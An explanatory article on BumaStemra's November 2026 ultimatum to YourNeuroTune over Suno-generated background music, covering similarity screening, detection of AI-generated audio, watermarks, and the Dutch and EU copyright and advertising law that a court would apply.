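Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.

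What the check flags depends on what its developers meant by "similar". A network trained to match audio with descriptions will rate two calm piano pieces as similar even if they share no melody, so it will flag many tracks that share only a style, which is legal. A network trained on cover versions learns to ignore the singer, key and instruments and compare the rest of the song. The second kind is much more useful for checking tracks against BumaStemra's repertoire.

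Such networks are good but far from perfect. Du and colleagues (2021) tested their network, *ByteCover*, on Da-TACOS, a public benchmark of 15,000 recordings. For each recording, the network ranked all the others by similarity. Its mean average precision was 0.71, where 1 means that every other version of the song ranks above every unrelated recording. Suppose a song has two other versions and the network ranks them first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, which averages to 0.75. A score of 0.71 means that the network usually puts some versions near the top but often ranks others below unrelated songs.

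Cover versions are whole songs, though, and a generated track might copy only a few seconds. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics on Raw Audio* (Batlle-Roca et al., 2024) tested several similarity measures on synthetic tracks containing known amounts of existing recordings. It concluded that its method could estimate exact replication when more than 10% of the audio was copied. In a three-minute track, that is more than 18 seconds, so an eight-second hook, at about 4%, would fall below the threshold. The test also used exact copies of the sound, which should be easier to find than a copied tune played on different instruments.

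Neither study measured how often a system misses a recognisable melody in a new AI-generated track, which is what YourNeuroTune needs to know. Their results don't translate directly into an error rate for the company's software, which may combine several methods and do better than any one of them.

### Misses and false alarms

Copying is probably rare in background music, so even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose YourNeuroTune screened 10,000 tracks, ten of which contained a recognisable part of an existing song, using software that caught 90% of copies and wrongly flagged 2% of original tracks. It would flag nine copies and about 200 original tracks, and miss one copy.

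A person would then have to listen to 209 pairs of songs, which is manageable. The company could also delete all the flagged tracks, since replacing them costs about 40 cents each. This gives it an advantage over a human composer, who would be reluctant to throw away 200 good pieces because software flagged them. A background music company can set a very low threshold for flagging, and it has no commercial reason to keep a doubtful track.

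The missed copy is more serious, because it would reach every gym through the shared catalogue. If 450 venues each played it once a day, that would be more than 13,000 public performances a month.

Human reviewers lower this risk. Models seem most likely to memorise famous songs, and a reviewer who knows pop music would notice "Daddy Cool" without software. For the same reason, a software check against a reference catalogue of well-known hits would cover much of the risk. An obscure song by a BumaStemra member is less likely to turn up in a track, but if it did, the reviewers would probably not recognise it and the catalogue might not contain it.

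No similarity threshold corresponds exactly to infringement, because a judge may give weight to a distinctive phrase and ignore a long stretch of commonplace ones. A similarity score of 71% doesn't show whether the matching phrases are distinctive or commonplace.

### What a clean result leaves open

If the software finds no match, this shows at most that the track does not closely resemble the songs in the reference catalogue in the respects the software compares. How useful that result is depends on the catalogue, but YourNeuroTune has not published how many works the catalogue contains, how many of them are by BumaStemra's members, or whether it consists of recordings, written melodies or both. The company has also not published the software's thresholds or error rates, or how many tracks it has rejected.

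Some of this secrecy may be justified. A competitor could copy the method, and a café owner would have little use for precise thresholds. But the company could have an outside researcher insert disguised copies of known songs among its tracks and report how many the software caught, without revealing how the software works. That would be much better evidence of how well the checks work than calling the catalogue large.

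Building the catalogue may require permission. To compare new tracks with existing songs, a company has to analyse those songs, which normally involves copying them first. The text and data mining exception could allow this, but BumaStemra has reserved its repertoire against mining to develop AI. It is debatable whether that reservation covers plagiarism checks, and it would seem odd for BumaStemra to object to a check that protects its own members. YourNeuroTune could avoid the problem by using a licensed database, and may already do so.

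Similarity screening cannot show how a model was trained. Suppose Suno trained a model on ten million songs without permission and the model then produced a piano track unlike any of them. The software would correctly report no match, even though Suno had copied all ten million songs. Screening would be just as necessary for a model trained entirely on licensed music, because the model could by chance produce a melody that belongs to someone else.

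BumaStemra objects both to the training and to the possibility that tracks contain recognisable parts of its members' songs. Good screening would be a strong answer to the objection about recognisable parts. To answer the objection about training, YourNeuroTune would need to show which model made each track, when, and what licences covered that model's training. Boles expects that a lawsuit would force the company to say in court what its similarity checks do, but its download records from Suno may matter more.

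## November 2026: BumaStemra's ultimatum

In his October interview, Jansen did not name the AI models YourNeuroTune works with. On Tuesday 24 November, BumaStemra said it had established that one of them was Suno. It threatened to sue unless YourNeuroTune stopped supplying the music and confirmed this by noon the next day.

### One day to stop

Reports differ on how much YourNeuroTune had to stop. Darroch wrote that its owners had to "cease trading". According to Nieuws.nl, BumaStemra only wanted the company to stop supplying music from an AI model trained on musicians' work without permission. The narrower version is probably right, because BumaStemra also said it does not oppose AI as such, and Boles describes the demand much as Nieuws.nl does.

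On that version, YourNeuroTune could have stayed in business by switching to another source of music, but it could hardly have switched within a day. Listening once to a thousand three-minute tracks takes 50 hours. The company would also have needed a generator that BumaStemra did not object to, and BumaStemra's own training licence had still been unfinished in January.

News of the ultimatum was online by about nine on Tuesday morning, 27 hours before the deadline. GEMA had waited four days between warning Suno and suing it. Boles attributes the hurry to the threat to BumaStemra's income, since venues could switch to AI catalogues long before any court rules on training. That threat is a good reason to sue soon, but it doesn't explain why BumaStemra allowed only one day. Even if all 450 of YourNeuroTune's customers had cancelled an average Buma licence, waiting another week would have cost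 BumaStemra about €3,500.

Michiel Laan, BumaStemra's commercial director, gave his reasons to Nieuwsuur, a current affairs programme on Dutch public television. He said that YourNeuroTune earns money from music that would not exist without the work of BumaStemra's members, while asking its customers to stop paying those members. According to Boles, Laan also believes that anyone who makes money from music must pay its creators. No report mentions a licence offer, so YourNeuroTune apparently could not have ended the dispute by paying.

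Laan's claim about the members' work is hard to test. A model trained on all of Suno's recordings except the Dutch ones would probably still make usable lounge music. The claim is easier to defend if it includes the foreign writers whom BumaStemra represents through its sister societies. His complaint about the customers would apply equally to a catalogue of rights-free music by human composers.

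*My works appear in an AI training dataset*, BumaStemra's answer to a question from members, states that using its repertoire to develop AI without permission infringes copyright and gives grounds for claiming compensation. It also says that BumaStemra reserved its rights in 2024, a date that the formal statement on its website does not give. The reservation therefore came after Suno had copied the music for its first test version. The answer is about companies that develop AI, but as far as anyone has reported, YourNeuroTune only uses what a developer sells.

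BumaStemra also objects that generated music can contain recognisable elements of existing compositions, but it does not appear to have identified a YourNeuroTune track that does. By contrast, Koda, the Danish society suing Suno, and PRS for Music, the British society that joined its case in December, commissioned a musicologist to compare a Suno track with a-ha's "Take On Me". *PRS for Music joins Koda's Suno lawsuit in Denmark* (Boles, 2026) reported the musicologist's conclusion that the track was beyond doubt a cover version, or else plagiarism showing that Suno had trained on the song. BumaStemra could commission similar comparisons, since any subscriber can hear YourNeuroTune's catalogue.

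### YourNeuroTune's answer

According to Boles, YourNeuroTune told Nieuwsuur that it had noted the ultimatum and would give a substantive response only if BumaStemra sued. Darroch reports that the company would wait for the outcome of any legal action before commenting, which, taken literally, means it would say nothing publicly until after a judgment. The company neither confirmed nor denied that it used Suno.

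A lawyer might well have advised this silence. BumaStemra had not set out its legal claims, and a detailed answer could have conceded facts that BumaStemra would otherwise have to prove, such as which tracks came from Suno and when. But customers, such as a gym owner who cancelled a licence because of YourNeuroTune's promise, still don't know whether the company can defend that promise.

Some references to BumaStemra reportedly disappeared from YourNeuroTune's website after the ultimatum, although BumaStemra believed the company was still supplying the music. Boles is the only source for the changes, and he does not quote the deleted text. A company might sensibly remove a line telling businesses to stop paying BumaStemra even if it believed the line was true, so the deletion is not much of an admission. It also wouldn't help customers who had already stopped paying because of the line, and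 BumaStemra may have saved the old pages.

### Why some outlets reported a lawsuit

There is no sign that BumaStemra had filed a suit by early December 2026. The outlets that reported one did not name a court, a date or a claim.

IBTimes UK published its article almost four hours after the deadline. A summary of the article says BumaStemra "is suing", but the caption under its photo says BumaStemra had told the Hilvarenbeek-based company to stop or face a lawsuit. The headline says YourNeuroTune faces "legal action", which could mean either a warning letter or a lawsuit. The writer may have assumed that BumaStemra sued once the deadline passed.

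The next day, 3voor12's *De Machine #297* (2026), a podcast from the Dutch public broadcaster VPRO, announced that BumaStemra was starting a lawsuit. Less than two hours later, Boles reported that BumaStemra had not filed one. His article of 7 December lists cases against Suno in Germany, Denmark, Canada and the United States, but none in the Netherlands. This is weak evidence that BumaStemra had still not sued, because a list of suits against Suno would not necessarily include one against YourNeuroTune.

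A Dutch lawsuit normally begins when a bailiff delivers a summons to the defendant, and neither side has to announce it, so BumaStemra could have started a case without the press noticing. But BumaStemra sent and publicised the ultimatum on the same day, so it would have little reason to keep a summons quiet.

Some coverage also overstated the precedents. Drimble's *BumaStemra gaat strijd aan met AI-muziek en dreigt met rechtszaak* (2026) says lawsuits against such AI platforms have already succeeded in the United States and Germany. GEMA won in Munich, but no American court has yet ruled on Suno's training.

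### How BumaStemra could recognise Suno's music

BumaStemra has not explained how it established that YourNeuroTune used Suno. It pointed out that the company's website mentions AI models, but that does not identify the supplier. BumaStemra may have had a tip from a customer or former employee, found a name in a file, or used origin detection, which automatically analyses a recording to tell whether an AI system made it, and which one.

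Suno would have been the best guess even without any analysis. According to Boles, the streaming service Tidal says 94% of the tracks it badges as AI come from Suno. Suno's true share of AI tracks may be lower, since a service can only badge the tracks it detects and Suno's seem easier to detect than most. Tracks people upload to a streaming service may also differ from those a background music company buys.

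### Traces of the decoder

The decoder that turns a song generator's codes into sound has to make many numbers out of few, which it does in several steps.

Suppose the last step goes from 8,000 numbers per second to 32,000. A common method is to insert three zeros after each number and then smooth the result with a filter that the decoder learned during training. If the input is simply 1, 1, 1, …, it becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … after the zeros. A perfect filter would turn this back into a constant signal. A learned filter is usually slightly uneven and might produce

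$$1.00,\ 1.01,\ 1.00,\ 0.99,\ 1.00,\ 1.01,\ 1.00,\ 0.99,\ \dots$$

The pattern repeats every four numbers, or 8,000 times per second, so the decoder has added an 8,000 Hz tone a hundredth as strong as the signal. Music varies, but the signals inside a decoder generally have a constant part, which causes a tone at the same frequency whatever the song. The earlier steps can leave tones at other frequencies. In the average spectrum of a whole track, the notes blur together and these tones remain as small, narrow peaks.

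Darius Afchar and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer proved in 2025 that such peaks result from the decoder's design, whatever music the model was trained on. They found the peaks in tracks from both Suno and Udio. A simple detector based only on the peaks was more than 99% accurate in several of their tests.

The peaks depend on the decoder's design, so they can help to tell one company's generator from another's but not whether the developer trained on Dutch songs. They may not reveal the version either, because they would stay in the same places if Suno kept the old decoder design for v6. A better way for BumaStemra to identify tracks from the retired models would be to find out what was in YourNeuroTune's catalogue before the v6 launch.

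### Trained classifiers and what defeats them

A developer can also train a neural network to find the traces, but must make sure that it learns to recognise the decoder and not, say, the styles that Suno's users prefer. In an earlier experiment, Afchar's team compressed real songs with the kind of codec that song generators use, then decoded them. Each song and its reconstruction had the same notes, voices and instruments, so the network could only tell them apart by the traces of the codec, which it did with 99.8% accuracy.

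The team warned against relying on that figure outside the laboratory, because the network could fail on edited audio or on music from a generator it had never encountered. In the example of the 8,000 Hz tone, speeding up the track by 6% raises it by a semitone and moves the tone to about 8,480 Hz, so a detector that checks for a peak at 8,000 Hz will miss it. Converting the track to an MP3 can remove the tone altogether, because MP3 encoders save space by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to hear, such as a faint tone behind louder music. At lower quality settings, they also cut off the highest frequencies, along with any peaks there.

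Developers can also train the network on edited tracks, which helps against the kinds of edits they anticipated. YourNeuroTune could weaken the traces unintentionally, since a music app may compress its tracks to save data and adjust them to the same loudness. If an investigator recorded the music on a phone in a busy gym, the noise would weaken the traces further. A digital copy from a paid subscription would be much better evidence.

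BumaStemra can test many tracks from the same supplier, which is a large advantage. Suppose a detector wrongly attributes 5% of other generators' tracks to Suno. One positive result would leave room for doubt. If ten tracks all tested positive, the chance of ten independent errors would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. But the errors may not be independent. If YourNeuroTune used a little-known generator with a decoder like Suno's, the detector could get all ten wrong for the same reason. Testing more tracks would not solve this problem, but using a second detector built on a different method might.

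### Watermarks and metadata

Watermarks are more reliable evidence, because the developer puts them there on purpose. One simple kind uses a secret sequence *s* of plus and minus ones. The developer multiplies the sequence by a small number *a* and adds it to the audio *x*, which gives the marked track *y*. To test a track, the developer multiplies it by the same sequence, number by number, and takes the average:

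$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i s_i = a + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i s_i$$

The music is unrelated to the secret sequence, so its contribution mostly cancels out and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. A three-minute track at 44,100 numbers per second has about 7.9 million. Even if the watermark is 200 times weaker than the music, the result for a marked track will be about 14 times the typical chance variation.

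Changing the speed breaks this simple version because the sequence no longer lines up with the audio. Practical watermarks are designed to handle such changes, but none survives every edit.

Suno announced in 2024 that it had developed an inaudible watermark for recognising its own tracks. Testing for the watermark requires information that Suno keeps secret, so BumaStemra would need Suno's cooperation, which it can hardly count on while accusing Suno of infringement.

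The EU AI Act's transparency and labelling requirements for AI-generated content, which Wolters Kluwer expected to take effect in August 2026, may make AI music easier to recognise. But a label saying only that a track is AI-generated would not help BumaStemra much in this dispute, because Jansen has already said that the music is AI-generated and BumaStemra needs to know which generator made it.

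Metadata can provide that. An audio file can store text such as a title, a date and the name of the program that made it, so an untouched download could contain Suno's name. But anyone can edit this text, and software often drops it when converting a file, so a missing name proves nothing. A surviving name is useful but easy to fake, unless the developer signed it cryptographically.

### BumaStemra's detection pilot

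BumaStemra already had some experience with origin detection. In May 2025, it reported that it had shared a large number of sound files with technology companies, whose systems gave each piece a confidence score for being fully AI-generated (BumaStemra, 2025). The systems could detect some generators, including Suno, more precisely than lesser-known ones. This makes it plausible that BumaStemra recognised Suno's music in the same way, although it has not said that it used these systems on YourNeuroTune's tracks.

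The systems also flagged some works that people had made before AI platforms became common. These must be false alarms, so old works are a convenient way to measure a system's false alarm rate. If a system flagged 50 of 10,000 works from before 2020, the rate on those works would be 0.5%. BumaStemra gave no such rate and said only that the technology was not yet fully reliable. The rate on new works could differ, because production methods have changed.

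In April 2026 BumaStemra extended the pilot from works registered by individual authors and composers to the catalogues that publishers submit. BumaStemra (2026) explained that it wants to avoid paying royalties on works without copyright, since that money would come out of real creators' income. It cited Deezer's findings that more than a third of the music Deezer received each day was AI-generated and that about 80% of the streams of this music were fraudulent. Deezer excludes those streams from royalty payments.

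The fraud figure has little bearing on YourNeuroTune, which earns its money from subscriptions rather than royalties. On a streaming service, a fraudster can use software to play a track thousands of times and collect the royalties.

False alarms also matter less in this dispute than in the pilot. If BumaStemra used a system with a 0.5% false alarm rate to decide on royalties, it would wrongly question 500 of every 100,000 works made by people, and their writers would have reason to complain. Nobody disputes that YourNeuroTune's tracks are AI-generated, so the error that could hurt BumaStemra's case is mistaking another generator's music for Suno's. BumaStemra has published no figures on how often that happens.

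### What musicians and researchers proposed

Drimble reports that musicians see the sale of AI music based on their work as a major threat to their profession, because they earn nothing from it. On the evening of the ultimatum, the Dutch public radio station NPO Radio 1 presented a more hopeful example. Its *Hoe AI en muzikanten wel samen kúnnen werken* (2026) compared two versions of "Raise A Glass" by Erik Lindeman, a Dutch country singer known from *The Voice of Holland*. He had made the song with the help of AI, then re-recorded it in a studio with session musicians from Nashville.

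In Lindeman's case, AI led to paid work for performers. Background music probably would not follow his example, since a company that can download finished tracks so cheaply has no commercial reason to hire a band. Origin detection would also miss his second version because none of its sound came from a decoder, even though AI helped create the song.

Five days after the ultimatum, Etienne Valk suggested a levy while answering viewers' questions for EenVandaag. AI services would pay into a fund to be divided among musicians and other creators. Policy advisers have also proposed this, but the Netherlands has not introduced it. Under a levy, BumaStemra would not have to prove that Suno made a particular track or trained on a particular song before its members got any money. Deciding how much each member should get would be much harder.

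## What a Dutch court would have to decide

GEMA and Koda sued the company that built the model. As far as anyone has reported, YourNeuroTune only buys tracks from that company. Boles says it is untested whether Dutch law makes such a reseller responsible for how a developer trained its model.

BumaStemra has so far complained in public statements and has not named a court or a law. Darroch quotes its view that the music is "hugely damaging to artists and composers", but damage alone is not a legal ground, because ordinary competition causes it too. The legal grounds in this table seem to fit BumaStemra's complaints best, but it has not announced any of them.

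| BumaStemra's complaint | Likely legal ground | What it would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks can contain recognisable parts of members' songs | Copyright Act | A specific track and the song it copies |
| Suno trained on members' music without permission | Civil Code, Article 6:162 (torts) | Unlawful training, and a duty not to sell the result |
| YourNeuroTune tells venues they can stop paying | Civil Code, Article 6:194 (misleading advertising) | What the company told businesses, and why it misled them |

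### Tracks that copy a song

Under the Dutch Copyright Act, nobody may copy a work or make it public without the rights holder's permission. Copying includes imitating part of a work in altered form. YourNeuroTune makes a copy when it downloads a track and stores it in its catalogue. If the track contains a protected melody, YourNeuroTune has itself infringed copyright, regardless of who trained the model. A judge can ban further copying even if the company never noticed the resemblance. For damages, BumaStemra would also have to show fault, which is usually not difficult against a business that sells music.

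The EU Court of Justice clarified the test for infringement on 4 December 2025 in two cases about furniture. In one, the Swedish manufacturer Asplund had accused the retailer Mio of selling dining tables very similar to its own, according to the Court's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). The other was between the Swiss manufacturer USM and the retailer konektra. A judge must ask whether creative elements of the work recur recognisably in the other product, according to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025). Neither the overall impression nor the work's degree of originality matters.

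If the same test applies to music, a bossa nova version of "Rasputin" could sound nothing like Boney M. overall and still infringe because the tune is recognisable. Two slow piano pieces could create the same mood without sharing anything protected. BumaStemra would first have to identify something the songwriter created. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements* (2025) explains that protection depends on free and creative choices, which probably rules out a plain descending scale or a common chord sequence. But a short phrase can be enough, because XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection* notes that even a small part of a work is protected if it reflects the author's intellectual creation.

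YourNeuroTune's best defence would be that the similarity is a coincidence. According to XLNC, independent creation remains a full defence if the defendant demonstrates it convincingly. Dutch courts tend to presume copying when two works are strikingly alike, and the defendant then has to disprove it. A human composer might do so by showing that she had never heard the earlier song. YourNeuroTune would find it very hard to disprove copying for a track from one of Suno's retired models, since Suno has said it trained on essentially all the music it could find online. It might be possible for a v6 track, if the song was not among the music Suno licensed for v6. But YourNeuroTune would need Suno's training records to prove that, and its subscription presumably gives it no right to see them.

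Etienne Valk told EenVandaag that some judges regard a reproduced passage as a rare system error and not as evidence of illegal copying. That view helps a developer who denies that its model contains songs, but it is of little help to a company that sells a track containing such a passage.

BumaStemra could also argue that YourNeuroTune communicates the music to the public. YourNeuroTune could answer that it supplies a limited number of businesses, and that only the gym plays the music to a public. The EU Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2015 from a Belgian broadcaster, SBS, which sent its programmes over a private line to a few distributors. But the Amsterdam court that heard the background music suppliers' case in 2018 found that their service did communicate music to the public. Another Dutch court held the organiser of the ParkCity Live festival jointly responsible for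 the music there because the organiser played an essential role in making it public. YourNeuroTune's software chooses which track plays in each gym and when, so its role is probably essential too. Even if the company won this point, it would still have copied the track.

BumaStemra's difficulty is finding a match, and a single match would gain it little, since YourNeuroTune could replace the track. But ten matches would suggest that the company's similarity screening doesn't work, and a judge might then order it to withdraw the catalogue until it had rechecked every track.

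### Tracks that copy nothing

The training complaint is harder to fit into Dutch law because it also covers tracks that resemble no existing song. If training without permission is infringement, as BumaStemra maintains, Suno is the infringer. To stop YourNeuroTune, BumaStemra would probably need the general tort rule in Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, under which an act is unlawful if it infringes a right, breaches a statutory duty or violates unwritten standards of proper conduct. Selling a piano piece that copies nobody does not obviously infringe a right or breach a statutory duty, so BumaStemra would have to rely on the unwritten standards.

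Its most useful EU precedent is the 2017 Filmspeler ruling. A Dutch seller, Jack Wullems, loaded a media player with links to websites that streamed films without permission, and advertised that buyers could watch for free. BREIN, the Dutch anti-piracy foundation, sued him. Although Wullems had not copied any films or run any of the websites, the Court held that selling the player was a communication to the public, because he had deliberately given buyers access to protected films while knowing that the sources were illegal. In GS Media, a 2016 case about hyperlinks, the Court had presumed that anyone who posts links for profit knows whether the linked material is illegal, unless they show otherwise.

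BumaStemra could draw parallels, since YourNeuroTune also works for profit and also advertises that customers avoid a payment. Since the ultimatum, YourNeuroTune can hardly claim to be unaware of the accusations against Suno or of the Munich ruling. If knowledge matters, its position is weaker for sales after 24 November than for earlier ones.

The two cases differ in what the customer receives. People who bought Wullems's player watched protected films, whereas a gym's members may hear only music that contains no protected song. Wullems was responsible for giving access to those films because of what he knew. If a track gives access to nobody's work, it is not clear what YourNeuroTune's knowledge would make it responsible for.

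Trade secrets law has a rule that would help BumaStemra, but copyright law has no equivalent. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, a product infringes if its production benefited significantly from a stolen secret, and anyone who sells it acts unlawfully if they knew or should have known about the theft. Replacing "stolen secret" with "unlicensed songs" gives almost exactly the complaint against YourNeuroTune. BumaStemra could argue that the directive shows what society expects of an honest trader, but a judge seems more likely to conclude that lawmakers knew how to write such a rule and did not write one for copyright.

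Dutch case law also makes this claim difficult. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about Decca, a company that ran radio beacons for ships and earned its money from receivers. A competitor, Holland Nautic, offered receivers that used Decca's signals without contributing to the cost of the beacons. The court held that profiting from someone else's effort is not unlawful in itself, even if it harms them. It left some room for exceptions when an achievement deserves protection comparable to an intellectual property right. Songs already have such a right, and YourNeuroTune would say that it protects a song only against music that resembles it.

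BumaStemra's best answer would be that Suno's effort was itself illegal. Dutch courts take a similar approach to profiting from another person's breach of contract, which is allowed in principle but can become unlawful in special circumstances. BumaStemra could say that YourNeuroTune knowingly uses the product of a mass infringement to compete with the victims and urges customers to stop paying them. This is close to what Michiel Laan said publicly, and a judge might well sympathise. But accepting this argument would create a new duty for everyone who sells AI output, including advertising agencies and game studios, and a lower court may be reluctant to do that.

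BumaStemra would also have to prove that the training was illegal. The training took place in the United States, so a Dutch judge would probably have to apply American law, as the Munich court did. American courts have yet to decide whether Suno's training was fair use. BumaStemra could instead point to the copies of songs that the Munich court found in Suno's models in Germany, but YourNeuroTune doesn't run those models. For v6, BumaStemra would first have to show that Suno used its members' songs.

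Finally, the court would have to decide what BumaStemra has lost. If a gym that plays nothing from the repertoire owes no licence fee, the €408 that an average venue no longer pays results from a choice the gym was free to make. An unpaid fee for AI training would be a separate loss, and Suno would be the obvious party to pay it.

### The promise that customers can stop paying

Boles is probably right that a case about the promise of fee-free music would be quick and narrow, while one about the underlying model would be slow and broad. BumaStemra has complained about the promise, although no report says it has called the promise misleading advertising.

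Article 6:194 of the Civil Code protects businesses against misleading public statements about goods and services, whether or not the advertiser meant to mislead anyone. BumaStemra would have an advantage on evidence, because the Code generally requires the advertiser to prove that the facts in its statement are correct and complete. YourNeuroTune might therefore have to show what its catalogue contains.

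The outcome could depend on the exact wording of YourNeuroTune's claims. "You no longer have to pay BumaStemra" may be true for a shop that plays only the company's tracks, but it is false for a gym that also has a radio at the front desk. If the company didn't mention this limit, a judge would have to consider how an ordinary café owner would understand the statement. "Rights-free music" goes further because it seems to rule out a bill from Sena too. The riskiest wording is "legally watertight", from the Dutch version of Sam Jansen's interview with Brouwers, because the law was not settled when he said it, whatever a court later decides. YourNeuroTune could reply that an interview about a start-up competition is not an advertisement, although the article does describe the service to potential customers.

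BumaStemra would need saved copies of the website, sales emails or statements from customers as evidence. Deleting the text does not necessarily end the matter. In a summons against a man accused of selling illegal television subscriptions online, BREIN said the advertisements had disappeared after repeated warnings, but he had never given an unconditional written promise to stop. YourNeuroTune has apparently made no such promise either.

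If BumaStemra won, the judge could forbid the claim and order a correction, such as an email to all 450 or so customers. YourNeuroTune could keep selling the same music with more careful wording. But an email explaining that BumaStemra and Sena might still send a bill could drive away many customers, because the saving is the main reason to subscribe.

### When a venue owes BumaStemra nothing

BumaStemra's own 2026 hospitality tariff defines music use as playing music from the repertoire that Buma manages. This supports YourNeuroTune's case, because a bar that plays nothing from that repertoire owes nothing under the tariff. Such a bar also does not need a copyright licence from a society that has no rights in the music.

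Avoiding the repertoire entirely is harder than it sounds. When a business said around 2009 that it only kept a radio on for the news, Buma replied that the news programme's theme tune and the station's jingles were also in its repertoire. A television in a gym would raise the same problem.

AI tracks can be part of BumaStemra's repertoire, since it lets members register works they made with AI tools. Members normally transfer the rights in their future works as well. If a YourNeuroTune adviser with production experience were a member and wrote new lyrics for a generated track, Buma would hold the public performance right in those lyrics, and every gym that played the track would need a licence. YourNeuroTune can avoid this by checking who is a member before anyone edits a track.

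In a dispute over a particular venue, Buma has to prove that the venue played its music, because Dutch law requires a claimant to prove the facts behind its claim. Buma doesn't need much evidence to do this. In Rechtbank Den Haag (2013), the District Court in The Hague heard a claim by Sena and Buma against an Italian restaurant, Borgo Antico. The owners said they owed Buma nothing because they mostly played old Italian folk music by composers who had been dead for more than 70 years. But an inspector had heard Sarah Connor's "French Kissing" there in November 2011, and in April 2012 inspectors heard four songs sung by Eros Ramazzotti and one by Lucio Dalla.

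The court noted that "mostly" old music implied at least some newer music. It treated the April visit as a random sample and assumed that the restaurant had also played newer songs at other times throughout 2010, 2011 and 2012. The owners had to pay Buma €1,477.92 for those three years, the amount a licence would have cost, and Sena €754.79 on top of what they had already paid. They had stopped taking part in the case by then, so nobody tested the court's reasoning closely.

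A judge who reasoned the same way about the example gym could order it to pay BumaStemra's full rate of €1,324.14 a year, or nearly €4,000 for three years, on the evidence of a few songs. The gym would have a better defence than the restaurant if YourNeuroTune's app keeps a log of every track and the gym has no other source of music. Inspectors can usually rely on almost any song they hear being in somebody's repertoire. In a 2007 case against a café owner, a Dutch court accepted that Buma and Stemra managed rights in virtually all the protected music in the world. That assumption makes less sense for a catalogue made up entirely of AI tracks.

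If an AI track contained a member's melody, the gym would need permission to play it, even if it had trusted YourNeuroTune's screening. The gym could then try to recover the cost from YourNeuroTune.

### The French carpet shops

A French retailer has already lost a case over music that a supplier sold as free of fees. In February 2009 the flooring chain Tapis Saint-Maclou hired Musicmatic France, later Storever, to provide music players for its more than 100 shops. The contract described the music as "libre de tous droits de diffusion" (free of all rights for public playing). The music came from Jamendo, a platform where artists publish recordings under licences that let the public listen for free. Artists could also join a programme that charged shops for music and gave the artists part of the income.

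In 2013 SACEM, the French society for songwriters and publishers, billed the chain on behalf of SPRE, which collects the fee that French law gives to performers and record producers. France's highest civil court upheld an order for the chain to pay €117,826.82, or less than €1,200 per shop, plus interest (Cour de cassation, 2019).

The suppliers argued that their boxes merely delivered a personalised selection of music. The court held that the shops had played the music to an indefinite number of potential listeners, and that the technology made no difference. It also agreed that, given Jamendo's conditions for publication, the artists had published their recordings for commercial purposes, so the fee was due. According to the appeal court, performers could not sign the fee away, and only the official society could collect it, even for artists who had never joined.

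The suppliers had argued that this was unfair to non-members, who would never receive the money. The appeal court was not convinced, noting that SPEDIDAM, one of the societies that pass on the fee, had 32,238 members in 2016 but had paid 87,910 people.

Storever had to reimburse the chain in full, and the court upheld the termination of the contract because Storever had breached it. Dutch contract law could give a gym a similar claim if YourNeuroTune promised music without fees and the gym was billed anyway. The claim's value would depend on the contract, which is not public, and on whether a small start-up could pay many customers at once. YourNeuroTune could recover very little of that money from Suno, whose terms limit its liability.

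The French ruling gives BumaStemra only limited support, because the money was for performers and producers, even though the songwriters' society sent the bill. The judges did not decide that a shop owes songwriters a fee for songs outside the society's repertoire. The ruling matters much more for Sena, because both countries' fees for recordings are based on the same EU directive, and in the Netherlands, too, only the official society may collect them. A Dutch shop that played Jamendo's music under the same contract would probably owe Sena a fee. The French judges did not have to consider whether the fee also applies to AI music, because every Jamendo recording had a human performer.

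### Whether Sena can charge for an AI recording

No outlet appears to have reported a claim by Sena against YourNeuroTune or its customers. Sena could in some respects have a better case than BumaStemra, because a producer's right in a recording, unlike copyright, doesn't require human creativity. Dutch law protects recordings of a performance or of "other sounds", so a recording of birdsong in a forest qualifies even though it involves no creative work and no performer.

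According to Sena's *Algemene voorwaarden algemene licenties*, its general terms for businesses, a venue owes the fee for recordings that someone released for commercial purposes and that Dutch law protects. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a generated file is a recording. YourNeuroTune could argue that recording means capturing sounds, whereas a song generator calculates a file. Sena could reply that a producer who makes a dance track entirely on a computer doesn't capture sounds either, and that nobody refuses to pay for dance music on that ground. The reply seems convincing based on the wording of the law alone. A judge who also considers the law's purpose may be less sure, since the right exists to reward investment in recordings and a Suno track costs 40 cents.

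The producer is whoever first makes the recording or has it made. That could be Suno, which ran the model, or YourNeuroTune, which ordered the track. Suno assigns its rights to paying subscribers, so YourNeuroTune would probably hold the rights in either case.

Dutch law divides the fee equally between performers and producers. An AI track has no performers, and its producer would be YourNeuroTune. The example gym would pay Sena up to €668 a year, and Sena would owe part of it to YourNeuroTune, which had told the gym not to pay. YourNeuroTune could say that it does not want the money. The French appeal court would not let performers waive their fee, but its reasons were about protecting performers, and a company giving up its own income to benefit its customers hardly needs protection. YourNeuroTune could also argue that it never released the tracks, because only subscribers can hear them,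 whereas Jamendo's artists had published theirs on an open platform.

An older Dutch case suggests how a judge might deal with Sena's evidence. In the early 2000s the District Court in The Hague ruled in a case involving Digi Music, which sent background music by encrypted satellite signal. Sena wanted 15% of Digi Music's revenue. The rate was based on 75 to 80% of the music being protected, because Sena could not then charge for recordings from certain countries. But Digi Music had deliberately used a lot of unprotected music.

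The court held that Sena had to prove how much protected music Digi Music used. Sena objected that its evidence would reveal which recordings were free of its fee, and that Digi Music would then try to avoid paying. The court saw nothing wrong with that. It found that only 20% of the music was protected, a quarter of 80%, which reduced the rate to 3.75%. Digi Music had proposed 1.25%, and the court settled on 2.5%, halfway between the two.

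This ruling helps YourNeuroTune. The court accepted that a supplier may choose its music to avoid a collecting society, and it based the fee on what the supplier actually used. If Sena and a business cannot agree on a fee, a judge can set one, and it could be low even if the judge considers AI tracks protected. But Digi Music still had to pay Sena something, even though four fifths of its music was free. Sena also still has a model agreement for background music suppliers, and a single ordinary recording in YourNeuroTune's catalogue could give Sena a claim against the company.

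### Who could sue, and how quickly

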